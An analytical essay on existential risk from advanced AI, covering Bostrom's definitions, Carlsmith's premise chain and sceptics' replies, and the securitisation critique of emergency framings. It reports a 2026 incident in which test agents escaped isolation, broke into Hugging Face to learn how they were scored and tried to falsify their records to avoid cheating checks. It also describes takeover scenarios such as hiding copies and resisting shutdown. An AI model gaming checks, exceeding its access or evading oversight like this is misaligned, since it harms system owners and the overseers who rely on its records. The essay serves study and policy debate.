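# Advanced AI as an existential risk: the securitisation critique and the replies to it

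## What existential risk from AI means and how it became a political subject

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many AI researchers, several heads of AI companies and a growing number of elected officials believe that advanced AI poses such a risk. Some critics think the danger is imaginary. Others grant that it may be real but object to the political effects of describing a technology as a threat to everyone's survival.

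### What counts as existential

The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by scope (how many people a disaster would affect) and intensity (how badly it would affect each of them). A stolen car is a personal risk that its owner can endure, while a genocide is local but terminal for its victims. An existential risk is both global and terminal, because the outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

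This definition depends more on whether the harm is permanent than on how many people die. Bostrom considers a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts for ten years. He calls both extremely horrible and notes that either could be terminal for the peoples it persecuted, but neither is an existential catastrophe, because humanity could eventually recover. A world government that used advanced surveillance or mind control to make revolt impossible might kill far fewer people than the war. It would still be an existential catastrophe if it never fell and closed off nearly everything that people could otherwise have achieved.

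Bostrom lists several ways an everlasting tyranny could arise, including one in which a small group controls the first superintelligent machine and chooses its goals. His definition of existential risk covers this kind of tyranny as well as extinction. The concept can therefore be invoked both by people who want emergency powers to stop dangerous AI and by people who fear that the holders of those powers will never give them back.

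Bostrom's later paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), restated the definition and divided existential risks into four classes, of which extinction is only one. Humanity might instead survive but stagnate permanently, far below the technology it could have reached. It might reach that technology but use it in a way that is dismal and irreparable. Or it might start well and later ruin its prospects. To explain why he sets all of these apart from ordinary disasters, Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only total extinction also removes every later generation, on a planet that may stay habitable for another billion years. He expected most people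 to see the greater difference between peace and the first war.

The definition causes some problems outside philosophy, partly because it depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk of its day, because he holds that a risk exists whenever the available evidence leaves some probability of disaster. In that sense, "AI poses an existential risk" is a fairly modest claim, since it can be true today even if every AI system ever built turns out to be harmless.

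The definition also depends on values. Bostrom concedes that somebody has to judge which futures would waste humanity's potential, and people will judge differently. Even philosophers who like the concept find it hard to define. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys several rival definitions and discusses, among other choices, whether to define a catastrophe by how things turn out or by the prospects beforehand. Suppose that a plague leaves humanity one chance in a hundred of ever rebuilding, and humanity rebuilds anyway. The plague would count as an existential catastrophe if judged by humanity's prospects at their worst, but not if judged by the outcome.

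Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose systems and the stronger systems that developers are trying to build. General-purpose systems can do many kinds of task, whereas older programs did one. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review advised by nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes a small example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a game, and the coin was always in the same spot during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

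In the same review, loss of control means that one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Misalignment makes this more likely, but control can also be lost without it. Somebody might order an obedient system to escape its restraints. People might also hand over so many decisions to AI that their control fades away without any system resisting them, which Bengio and colleagues treat separately as passive loss of control. Much of the literature never explains what being in control would consist of, a gap that *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) criticises.

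### The claim, the framing and the policies

Arguments about AI and extinction tend to run together a claim, a framing and a set of policies.

AI poses an existential risk if it has a real chance of ending humanity or permanently ruining its future. According to Bengio and colleagues, some experts find outcomes as extreme as extinction plausible, while others reply that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

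A framing is a way of describing a problem, and it suggests whom the problem threatens, what the threat is and what people may do about it. For example, people might accurately describe the same misaligned AI system as a defective product, which calls to mind recalls and lawsuits, or as a threat to the survival of the species, which calls to mind wars and emergencies.

People use the framing to support policies that range from public money for safety research to licences, secrecy, surveillance of computing centres or an outright ban.

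A warning about existential risk from AI can be true and still increase the danger if it is framed as a matter of national survival. Suppose that a country's AI laboratories really do have a one-in-twenty chance of building a system that permanently escapes human control. The president tells the nation that it is in a fight for survival and uses the speech to justify moving the laboratories into a secret military programme. Outside researchers can then no longer examine the systems for faults. A rival state hears the speech, concludes that it has fallen behind, and cuts its own safety testing to catch up.

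Presenting AI as an existential threat can do some good even if the claim is false. In a second version of the example, the president gives the same speech, but nothing these laboratories could build would ever escape control. This time the legislature takes fright and passes a law requiring the laboratories to report accidents and admit independent testers, who find flaws that criminals would have used to break into hospital computers.

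So evidence on one point often leaves the others open. Proof that a company profits from talk of extinction doesn't show how dangerous its systems are. If a researcher proves that an AI system deceives its testers, that strengthens the case for the risk, but doesn't yet show that a government should run the laboratories. The points are still related, because the likelier the catastrophe, the more a reasonable person might put up with to prevent it. But justifying particular measures takes a separate argument about whether they would reduce the risk and what drawbacks they would have, and people on both sides often skip it.

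### From philosophy to politics

The worry that AI could threaten humanity is older than the term "existential risk". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from a Washington think tank, traces it to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. In 2002 Bostrom listed the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of probability, and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody might switch off.

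Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, in part to study existential risks, according to the Alignment Forum's entry *Existential risk*. His book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. That year, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell warned the public that the long-term effect of AI would depend on whether anyone could control it at all. The argument was still mainly among academics.

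Existential risk from AI became the subject of a public campaign in 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The letter made a claim about risk, framed the issue by asking whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization", and proposed a specific policy. Besides survival, it raised concerns about propaganda and the automation of jobs.

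People were disputing the framing within days of the letter bringing it to a wide audience. Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that four AI experts were unhappy that the letter had cited their work.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but leaders of Meta did not.

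The sentence makes a claim and frames the risk but proposes no policy, which probably helps explain why people with such different interests could all sign it. The organisers wanted it short. They hoped to make severe risks easier to talk about and to let experts see how many of their colleagues shared the concern. But its brevity left unclear what should follow. Governments deal with pandemics through vaccines, disease reporting and public health agencies, and with nuclear war through deterrence, secrecy and treaties. The sentence does not specify which of these AI policy should resemble. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) emphasised the nuclear comparison. Its headline put the risk on a scale with nuclear war, and its text mentioned J. Robert Oppenheimer and the early debates over atomic energy. It also called for action on the harms that AI was already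 causing.

Governments took up the subject and then partly dropped it. Leaders at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 commissioned the series of scientific reviews that Bengio chairs. Two summits later, in Paris in February 2025, policymakers turned away from existential risk. Brookings welcomed the change, arguing that AI systems able to threaten humanity were a long way off and that other harms were more urgent. Campaigners, meanwhile, increased their demands. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could do it safely. More than 134,000 people have signed it.

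In 2026, warnings from inside AI companies reached the legislature. *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) reported that in July OpenAI and Anthropic backed a call for governments to coordinate a way to slow risky jumps in AI capability. Both companies said they had already halted some development over safety concerns and resumed it after adding safeguards. On 8 September, researchers at Anthropic publicly warned that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. This is one expert's personal estimate, but it comes from a senior employee of a company that builds advanced AI.

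Politicians reacted within days. Senator Bernie Sanders invited senators of both parties to a private briefing on the dangers, to be held on 16 September with Hinton and Tegmark among the speakers, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026). *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (Geo News, 2026) described growing alarm among both Democrats and Republicans. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), one House Democrat said that Congress should "act with urgency". Several bills were already before Congress. Opponents of the bills also appealed to danger, but to the nation rather than the species. They argued that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the United States may fall behind.

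By the autumn of 2026, legislators commonly spoke of existential risk, a concept from philosophy, and some of the people warning about it worked for the firms building the technology. Critics think this language now needs close scrutiny. Many of them draw on the theory of securitisation, which concerns how people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that permits measures beyond normal politics. They ask what people in power will be able to do once the public believes that AI could kill everyone, and who will be able to stop them.

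## The argument that advanced AI could end or permanently cripple humanity

The argument that AI poses an existential risk depends on several claims, all of which must hold for the conclusion to follow. The oldest is I. J. Good's idea that machines could design ever better machines, a process he called an intelligence explosion. To explain what such machines might do, Nick Bostrom later argued that a system can combine any level of intelligence with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis), and that the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, are useful for very different goals (instrumental convergence).

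Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the argument step by step in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. People cannot say precisely what they want from a machine. Whatever its goal, the machine has reason to protect itself and gather resources. It may improve itself until it is far cleverer than people. When they notice it is doing the wrong thing and try to switch it off, it resists, and by then they cannot outwit it.

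Later writers revised this chain of argument in opposite directions. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, weakened its assumptions so that it needs neither a sudden intelligence explosion nor a single machine that dominates the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the argument more absolute in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a sharply critical article, describes their version as the old chain with certainty in place of probability.

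Leaving aside what divides these writers, the case has six premises:

1. Developers will build AI systems far more capable than today's.
2. Some of these systems will pursue goals over long periods.
3. Their goals may differ from the ones people intended, and people will find this hard to check.
4. Systems with such goals will gain by acquiring power and resisting correction.
5. People may fail to stop them.
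6. The loss will be permanent.

A system has a goal, in this sense, if it reliably steers events towards some outcome, whether or not it has feelings or malice.

### Capable systems with the wrong goals

For years developers have improved AI largely by spending more on computing power, and the gains have followed regular curves known as scaling laws. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, take these curves as a reason to expect AI of roughly human ability before long, and perhaps self-improving AI after that. El Louadi draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that the curves would bend sharply if machines were beginning to improve themselves, but they have stayed smooth. He adds that people came up with every major design advance from 2023 to 2025. Meanwhile, annual research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, but the yearly gain on MMLU,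 a standard exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

The exam figures are weak evidence, because a score that is already high has little room to rise. The smooth curves are better evidence, but only against Good's explosion, since steady growth can still take machines well past human ability. Cappelen and colleagues also point out that millions of systems could end up running much of the economy and many weapons, even if each is only about as able as a person. Carlsmith requires only that AI outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. To reject the first premise in that form, a sceptic has to believe that progress will stop before this point, not just that it will be gradual.

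Even a brilliant system might be fairly safe if it only answered questions. Carlsmith expected companies to want more than that, because much valuable work involves making a plan and carrying it out. He thought planning might also emerge as a by-product of training. But he allowed that collections of narrow tools might do the same work without a planner. That remains possible, but companies already use agents (AI programs that carry out tasks of many steps on their own), and the second of the six premises is now the closest to plain fact. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in one set of experiments in July 2026, and that many of them ran for several days.

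The third premise is an old worry. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then could not eat. Modern AI adds a difficulty, because developers don't write down a system's goals. They reward behaviour they can measure, and during measurement a system whose goal is to help may behave just like one whose goal is to score well.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. El Louadi argues from present models, which tend to flatter their users. He thinks this shows they are too deferential rather than coldly calculating, and says standard techniques have cut the rate of catastrophic failures by orders of magnitude.

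Carlsmith answers the hope that intelligence brings good values with the example of a chess program built to lose. Making the program more intelligent would make it better at losing, and even a full understanding of why people like to win would give it no reason to start winning. Flattery looks more like a small case of the problem than a counterexample, since the makers wanted accurate answers and got pleasing ones. A falling failure rate is reassuring only if systems behave the same way when nobody is testing them, but Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

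Still, Carlsmith gave this premise a probability of only 40%. A system with imperfect goals can be safe in practice if it behaves well in the situations it actually encounters, and developers have some control over those situations and over what the system can do.

### Power, correction and permanence

Bostrom's best-known illustration of the fourth premise is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might kill people to stop them from switching it off, or to use their bodies as material. The example is deliberately silly, but the same reasoning applies to other goals, because a machine can't pursue any of them once it is switched off. Carlsmith contrasts such an AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread or outwit the people containing it, as the AI would.

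A system may not seek power even if power would be useful to it. An agent with an hour-long task has little to gain from a coup, and a failed attempt would keep it from finishing the task. Swoboda and colleagues also report an argument by Blake Richards and other researchers that a superintelligence would protect humanity because it would depend on people for energy and computer chips, much as people depend on plants for oxygen. But this dependence would last only until machines could do the work themselves. The premise also requires only some systems to seek power, not all or even most. In Carlsmith's version, some of the systems in use must do so on a scale that causes more than $1 trillion of damage, or about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Cappelen and colleagues also reply to critics that it is unclear whether people could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than themselves.

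Many sceptics accept all this but dispute the fifth premise. The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the danger of a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI exterminating them and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he was worried too, though mainly about malicious use.) Swoboda and colleagues combine such remarks into what they call the checkpoints argument. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction and then fail to shut it down, and they could intervene at each step.

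They expect the later checkpoints to offer little protection, because a superintelligence could steal access to weapons that nobody had granted it, hide copies of itself in many places, and work its way into power grids and banks until shutting it down would wreck the society that tried. This is a fair reply to Schmidt, but it depends mostly on the definition of superintelligence, since a machine that is better than people at everything is by definition better at getting past checkpoints. The later checkpoints offer substantial protection against the systems Carlsmith describes, which are better than people at some things and worse at others. Those systems would need money, computers and factories, which are hard to acquire unnoticed, and they would face defenders with AI of their own. Carlsmith thought that a run of frightening but limited failures might well lead to recalls, laws and treaties,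 and he noted that countries have held back from human cloning and, after well-known accidents, from nuclear power.

Swoboda and colleagues think the first checkpoint, not building a dangerous system, is the most promising, on two conditions. People would have to recognise that a system was dangerous before they finished it, although new abilities often surprise developers. Rival companies would also have to hold back together. No leading laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic reported temporary halts in 2026, which is a slight improvement.

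Another popular argument, as Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, is that AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human frailty, such as ignorance, carelessness or greed. On this view, reducing that frailty would reduce the risk, and people have good reasons to do that anyway, so there is little need to spend much on studying machine takeovers.

Human frailty may not be the only source of danger, since several research teams might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when somebody combines their results. A defender of the argument can call this frailty too, but then every technological disaster in history comes from human frailty and the claim is uninformative. Working out which failings matter most may also require studying the scenarios that the argument would set aside. The argument concerns where to spend effort, so even if it is sound, catastrophe becomes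 less likely only to the extent that people actually become less careless.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that oversight could work forever. Every safeguard has some fallible part, such as a tired supervisor or a faulty off switch, and over thousands of years small risks add up. In principle, the total risk can stay low if safety techniques improve fast enough to make the yearly risk shrink quickly. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety will not increase in step with danger. Each new capability may open a period in which the safeguards lag, and one such period could be enough for oversight to fail.

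The sixth premise is that an involuntary and permanent loss of power to AI would count as an existential catastrophe, and Carlsmith puts the chance of this at 95%. People have overthrown human tyrants, who age and need soldiers, but AI systems that had taken control could copy themselves and keep watch indefinitely. They might kill people as rivals, ruin the air and water through indifference, or leave people alive with no say in anything that matters. Some optimists object that a future under AI might be good, particularly if the machines were conscious and flourishing. Carlsmith allows that sharing power with AI may eventually be right, but he thinks people should choose it knowingly. The permanence of an involuntary loss also gives force to maxipok, Bostrom's rule that people should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

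### Multiplying the premises

Some made-up numbers illustrate how the conclusion depends on each premise. Suppose the six premises have probabilities of 90%, 90%, 50%, 80%, 50% and 90%, each assuming the earlier ones are true. Their product is a little under 15%, so the conclusion is improbable even though every premise is at least as likely as not. Raising the chance that people stop a dangerous system from 50% to 95%, with the other estimates unchanged, cuts the result tenfold, to about 1.5%.

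Estimating the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true makes a large difference. A forecaster who ignores this assumption might estimate separately that AI has a 50% chance of acquiring bad goals and that people have a 50% chance of failing to stop a dangerous system. Multiplying these estimates treats the two failures as independent, so both occur 25% of the time. But suppose the AI industry is equally likely to turn out careful or reckless, and that each failure has a 10% chance of occurring if it is careful and a 90% chance if it is reckless. Each failure still has an average probability of 50%, but both now occur together 41% of the time, because an industry that fails in one way is probably reckless and therefore likely to fail in the other. The overall risk rises from 15% to 24%.

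Carlsmith made his estimates in this conditional form in 2021, for the period up to 2070.

| Carlsmith's premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold |
|---|---|
| Building AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building versions that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building versions that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% |
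| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith's overall estimate had risen above 10%. These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, and he asked readers not to rely on them too heavily. His low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He worried that detailed stories about the future usually turn out wrong, and that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already alarmed by it. Other errors would make the estimate too low. Forecasters hesitate to give any single step a probability near 100%, so an argument with more steps tends to get a lower probability. AI could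 also take power in a way that doesn't satisfy all the premises, so the product is a lower bound.

Cappelen and colleagues instead ask how humanity might survive. Science might hit a barrier, the world might ban further development, the machines might have harmless goals, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Destruction requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 6.25%. At 90% each it is one in ten thousand, and at 10% each it is 66%. Optimists using this method must say which of the four they are counting on. The method overstates the danger if there are other ways to survive that it omits, and Carlsmith's list may likewise omit ways to perish. Neither calculation can be more reliable than the guesses that go into it, but both are useful for showing where two people disagree.

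### Catastrophe without a machine revolt

AI could cause disaster even without disobeying people. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe five ways AI could bring about the death of nearly everyone: states, other institutions, individuals or the AI itself could intend it, or it could happen without anyone intending it. Humanity has to avoid all five. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that the question is how much power the technology gives whoever or whatever directs it, not whether it obeys, because even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could do enormous harm in the service of a dictator or a doomsday cult.

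The disaster could also be gradual. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive catastrophes, in which one overwhelming event ends or cripples humanity, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh imagines a 2040 in which faked evidence has made public argument nearly impossible, criminals have used household devices to attack power grids, governments watch everybody, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these would end civilisation alone, but they worsen one another, as frightened governments watch more closely and citizens trust them less.

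This story is easier to believe than one about a paperclip machine because each part extends something that already happens. Its ending is the weak point, because societies have recovered from plagues, wars and the collapse of states, and something would have to prevent recovery this time. The surveillance in the story might do so if it left behind a government that nobody could remove. Without some such mechanism, humanity would suffer a terrible century but could still recover, so the result would not be an existential catastrophe.

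Chin (2025) complains in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that talk of extinction is mostly vague, and that few people explain step by step how today's systems could come to threaten humanity. Nielsen gives three reasons why such an explanation is hard to give. First, if a person can describe a path to extinction, finding it didn't take superhuman intelligence. Second, a truly convincing argument would lead people to prevent the outcome. Third, anybody who found a workable path would be unwise to publish it. These are good reasons for withholding details, but they aren't evidence of the danger, since they would apply equally if no path existed.

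### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

El Louadi's main objection is that nobody has ever observed sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness in a machine, or misalignment that people cannot fix, all of which the argument depends on. He says their absence after sixty years should make people more sceptical. It should count as some evidence against the argument, but less than the sixty years suggest, because for most of that time no computer came close to having the abilities in question.

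In the official assessment early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, studied agents at several leading companies. According to BestHub's summary, *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR saw no sign that the agents were pursuing power over the long term, but expected their abilities to keep growing quickly.

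In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security problems found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had tried to isolate them from one another. Roughly 700 of them then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and colleagues (two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation) spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done, and counted more than 70,000 messages and files.

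OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents problems with no legitimate solution, and they looked for a way to cheat, not for money or weapons. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical. At least a fifth of the agents whose records the investigators examined showed interest in falsifying those records, and about 7% managed it in small trials. They did this because they believed the scorer would check the records for signs of cheating. It would not have, and they could have got full marks by submitting answers they had already worked out.

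The incident bears most directly on the middle premises of the argument about extinction. The agents kept working for days towards an outcome that their makers had not intended. Nobody had told them to enter another company's computers. They did it because access was useful for something else, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that strategic misalignment remained unobserved, a claim that is much harder to maintain now.

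The evidence on whether people can stop such systems is mixed. After heavy activity by its agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI investigated, paused some of its tests, replaced the affected system and approved a restart on 7 July, but by the next day agents were communicating again. The break-in did end, however. Many of the agents stopped on 12 July, probably because some outside process shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, although the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems went on for longer.

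The incident provides very little evidence about whether AI could disempower humanity, and none about whether the loss would be permanent. The agents were trying to get a pass mark, on computers that people owned and could switch off, and there is no sign that they meant to harm anybody. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is very different from an AI protecting its own survival at all costs, though a group with a common purpose might be no safer. The conditions were also unusual. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the company had deliberately turned off its filters against cyberattacks for the rest. Wijk and colleagues note that at least one agent recognised the scheme as malicious and refused to join.

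The terms of the investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also relied heavily on AI to read the records, and caught it making mistakes. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, went further in a personal capacity, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last. She may be right, but the events of July don't settle the question, because the answer depends on how quickly AI's abilities grow from here.

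Experts still disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause such a disaster. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* sorts forecasters into four groups, from those who think external control of AI will be enough to those who consider alignment unsolvable and disaster nearly certain. It also marks which forecasters lead or co-founded companies that build AI. Swoboda and colleagues observe that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, both pioneers of modern AI, disagree so much that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong.

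Averaging the guesses would not help much, because they cover different outcomes and periods. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for the death of every human within ten years. Carlsmith's similar figure covers the decades to 2070 and includes futures in which people survive but are disempowered. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years.

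## Securitisation theory: how an issue becomes a matter of security

Experts disagree so widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe that governments will have to decide whether to act long before anyone settles the question. Scholars can apply securitisation theory without first establishing whether the threat is real.

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its standard form in their 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Other scholars call them the Copenhagen School, after the city whose peace research institute brought them together. They joined a debate about how broadly to define security. In the 1980s, reformers wanted the term to cover pollution, poverty and migration as well as armies, partly because they hoped these problems would then get the urgency and money that usually go to defence. The Copenhagen School was wary of this. According to Critical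 Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), its members thought that the language of security puts the state at the centre and encourages responses that escalate outside the limits of law and ordinary politics. In the security dilemma, a classic example of such escalation, one state arms to protect itself, its neighbours cannot tell whether it means to attack, and they arm too, which leaves everybody less safe.

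### The parts of the theory

Philosophers of language call an utterance that performs an action a speech act. For example, a person who says "I promise" makes a promise by saying it. Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) applied this idea to the word "security". An official who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are needed to stop it.

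The political scientist Paul Roe tested the theory on Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003. The securitising actor, whoever makes the claim of a threat, was the prime minister, Tony Blair. The threat was Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, which Blair said might reach terrorists. The referent object, the thing the actor says needs protection, was Britain. The extraordinary measure was war. The audience, the people whose agreement the actor needs, was above all the House of Commons, which voted by 412 to 149 for the use of force on 18 March 2003.

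Until the Commons voted, Blair had only made a securitising move. If it had refused, his speech would have been the same, but there would have been no securitisation. Léonard and Kaunert, in *Reconceptualizing the audience in securitization theory*, describe the school's view that an issue becomes a security issue only after the audience accepts the move. A frightening speech about AI is therefore evidence that somebody has tried to securitise it, but evidence that the attempt succeeded has to come from how the audience responded.

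Speakers often describe the referent object too broadly. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* gives the example of suicide terrorism, which people often call a global threat although it worries some populations much more than others. The theory leads people to ask whose security a speaker means and who is supposed to provide it.

Wæver counts a danger as a matter of security only if it could "alter the premises for all other questions". A conquered country no longer sets its own taxes or runs its own schools, so a government facing invasion can argue that defence must come first. Bostrom's case for maxipok applies the same reasoning to humanity, since people who permanently lose their future cannot achieve anything else they hoped for. This similarity helps explain why critics of the existential-risk framing turned to securitisation theory.

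The 1998 book also lists conditions that help a move to succeed. The speech should have the plot of a security argument, with a mortal danger, a point of no return and a possible way out. The speaker needs authority with the audience. It also helps if the supposed threat resembles something people already fear, such as tanks at a border.

### Why Wæver wanted less security

Wæver thinks it is a confusion to make more security the goal. People facing a threat are secure if they have an answer to it and insecure if they don't, but they live with the threat either way. They would be better off if the issue were never treated as a matter of security, as most French and German people today give no thought to the possibility of war between their countries.

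Wæver draws much of his argument from Eastern Europe during the Cold War. Communist governments regarded almost any contact with Western society as a danger to the system. Wæver writes that trying to force change on such rulers is like playing a game against somebody who can change the rules at any time. Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor, therefore set out to reassure them. If they had less to fear, they would have fewer excuses for repression, and East and West could negotiate more of their dealings. Wæver calls this desecuritisation, the return of an issue from emergency treatment to ordinary politics. He thinks reassurance softened the regimes before the revolutions of 1989, though he doesn't claim that it directly caused the revolutions. He describes the regimes' final collapse as a failed speech act. In earlier crises a new leader had called for order and the elite had complied,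 but in 1989 nobody wanted to make the call.

Wæver also discusses the environment, which is closer to AI because activists were raising the alarm as well as officials. He accepts that the word "security" mobilises people, but argues against using it here. Armies and intelligence services know how to repel organised violence, which is of little use against pollution. The word also encourages people to look for an enemy abroad and overlook what their own country contributes to the problem. And it encourages them to defend whatever already exists, whether or not it deserves protection. He quotes Buzan's suggestion that it might be better to make producers and consumers account for environmental costs than to give the state the kind of emergency powers used in war.

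Much of this applies to AI. A government that thinks of AI mainly as a foreign danger may give less attention to faults in its own laboratories. But Wæver's argument about intent applies poorly. He points out that security has traditionally concerned a contest of wills, whereas environmental damage is generally unintentional. Carlsmith contrasts nuclear contamination with a misaligned AI system, which might work against the people trying to contain it.

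Duck of Minerva's *Securitization Forum* sums up the school's advice as treating the environment as the environment and religion as religion, by the methods proper to each. The Copenhagen School holds this as a general preference and allows that emergency treatment is sometimes right. Wæver says that a country needs adequate military strength when a foreign army crosses its border. His preference is most convincing where ordinary politics has time to work and where rulers are likely to abuse special powers, abuse he thinks is hard to prevent. The second condition probably holds for AI. The first depends on how soon AI becomes dangerous, which experts disagree about.

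### Threats, risks and routines

Governments can also take a danger seriously without declaring an emergency. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, distinguishes threats, which cause harm directly, from risks, which are the conditions that make harm possible. A town below a dam that is about to burst faces a threat and has to evacuate. If the dam's spillway is too small for a once-in-a-century flood, the town faces a risk and should budget for a bigger spillway. Riskification means presenting an issue as a risk, so that the natural response is lasting precaution rather than defence. Corry developed the idea by critically reading literature that suggested climate change had already become a security issue in the Copenhagen School's sense.

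*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) adapts a scheme by Mark Rhinard and colleagues that compares both approaches with ordinary politics. The last row of the table below applies the scheme to AI.

| | Threat | Risk | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | Direct harm to something valued, which may not survive | Conditions that could lead to harm | Something people can measure, adjust and govern |
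| What the speaker wants | Defence against an outside danger | Better governance and more resilience | The best trade-off with other goods |
| What this justifies | Secrecy and action without the usual limits | Precautions, including safety margins | Compromise |
| An AI example | Moving laboratories into a secret military programme | Requiring tests before a company releases a powerful system | Weighing the benefits of AI tutors against their cost |

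Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call the middle approach risk-based securitisation, but Corry says it is not securitisation. If precautions count as securitisation, a law that requires safety tests is evidence that a government has securitised AI. Under Corry's usage, a country can regulate AI strictly without ever having securitised it. He doesn't think riskification is harmless, however. An emergency can end when the enemy surrenders, but precautions may continue indefinitely because the risk may never quite disappear.

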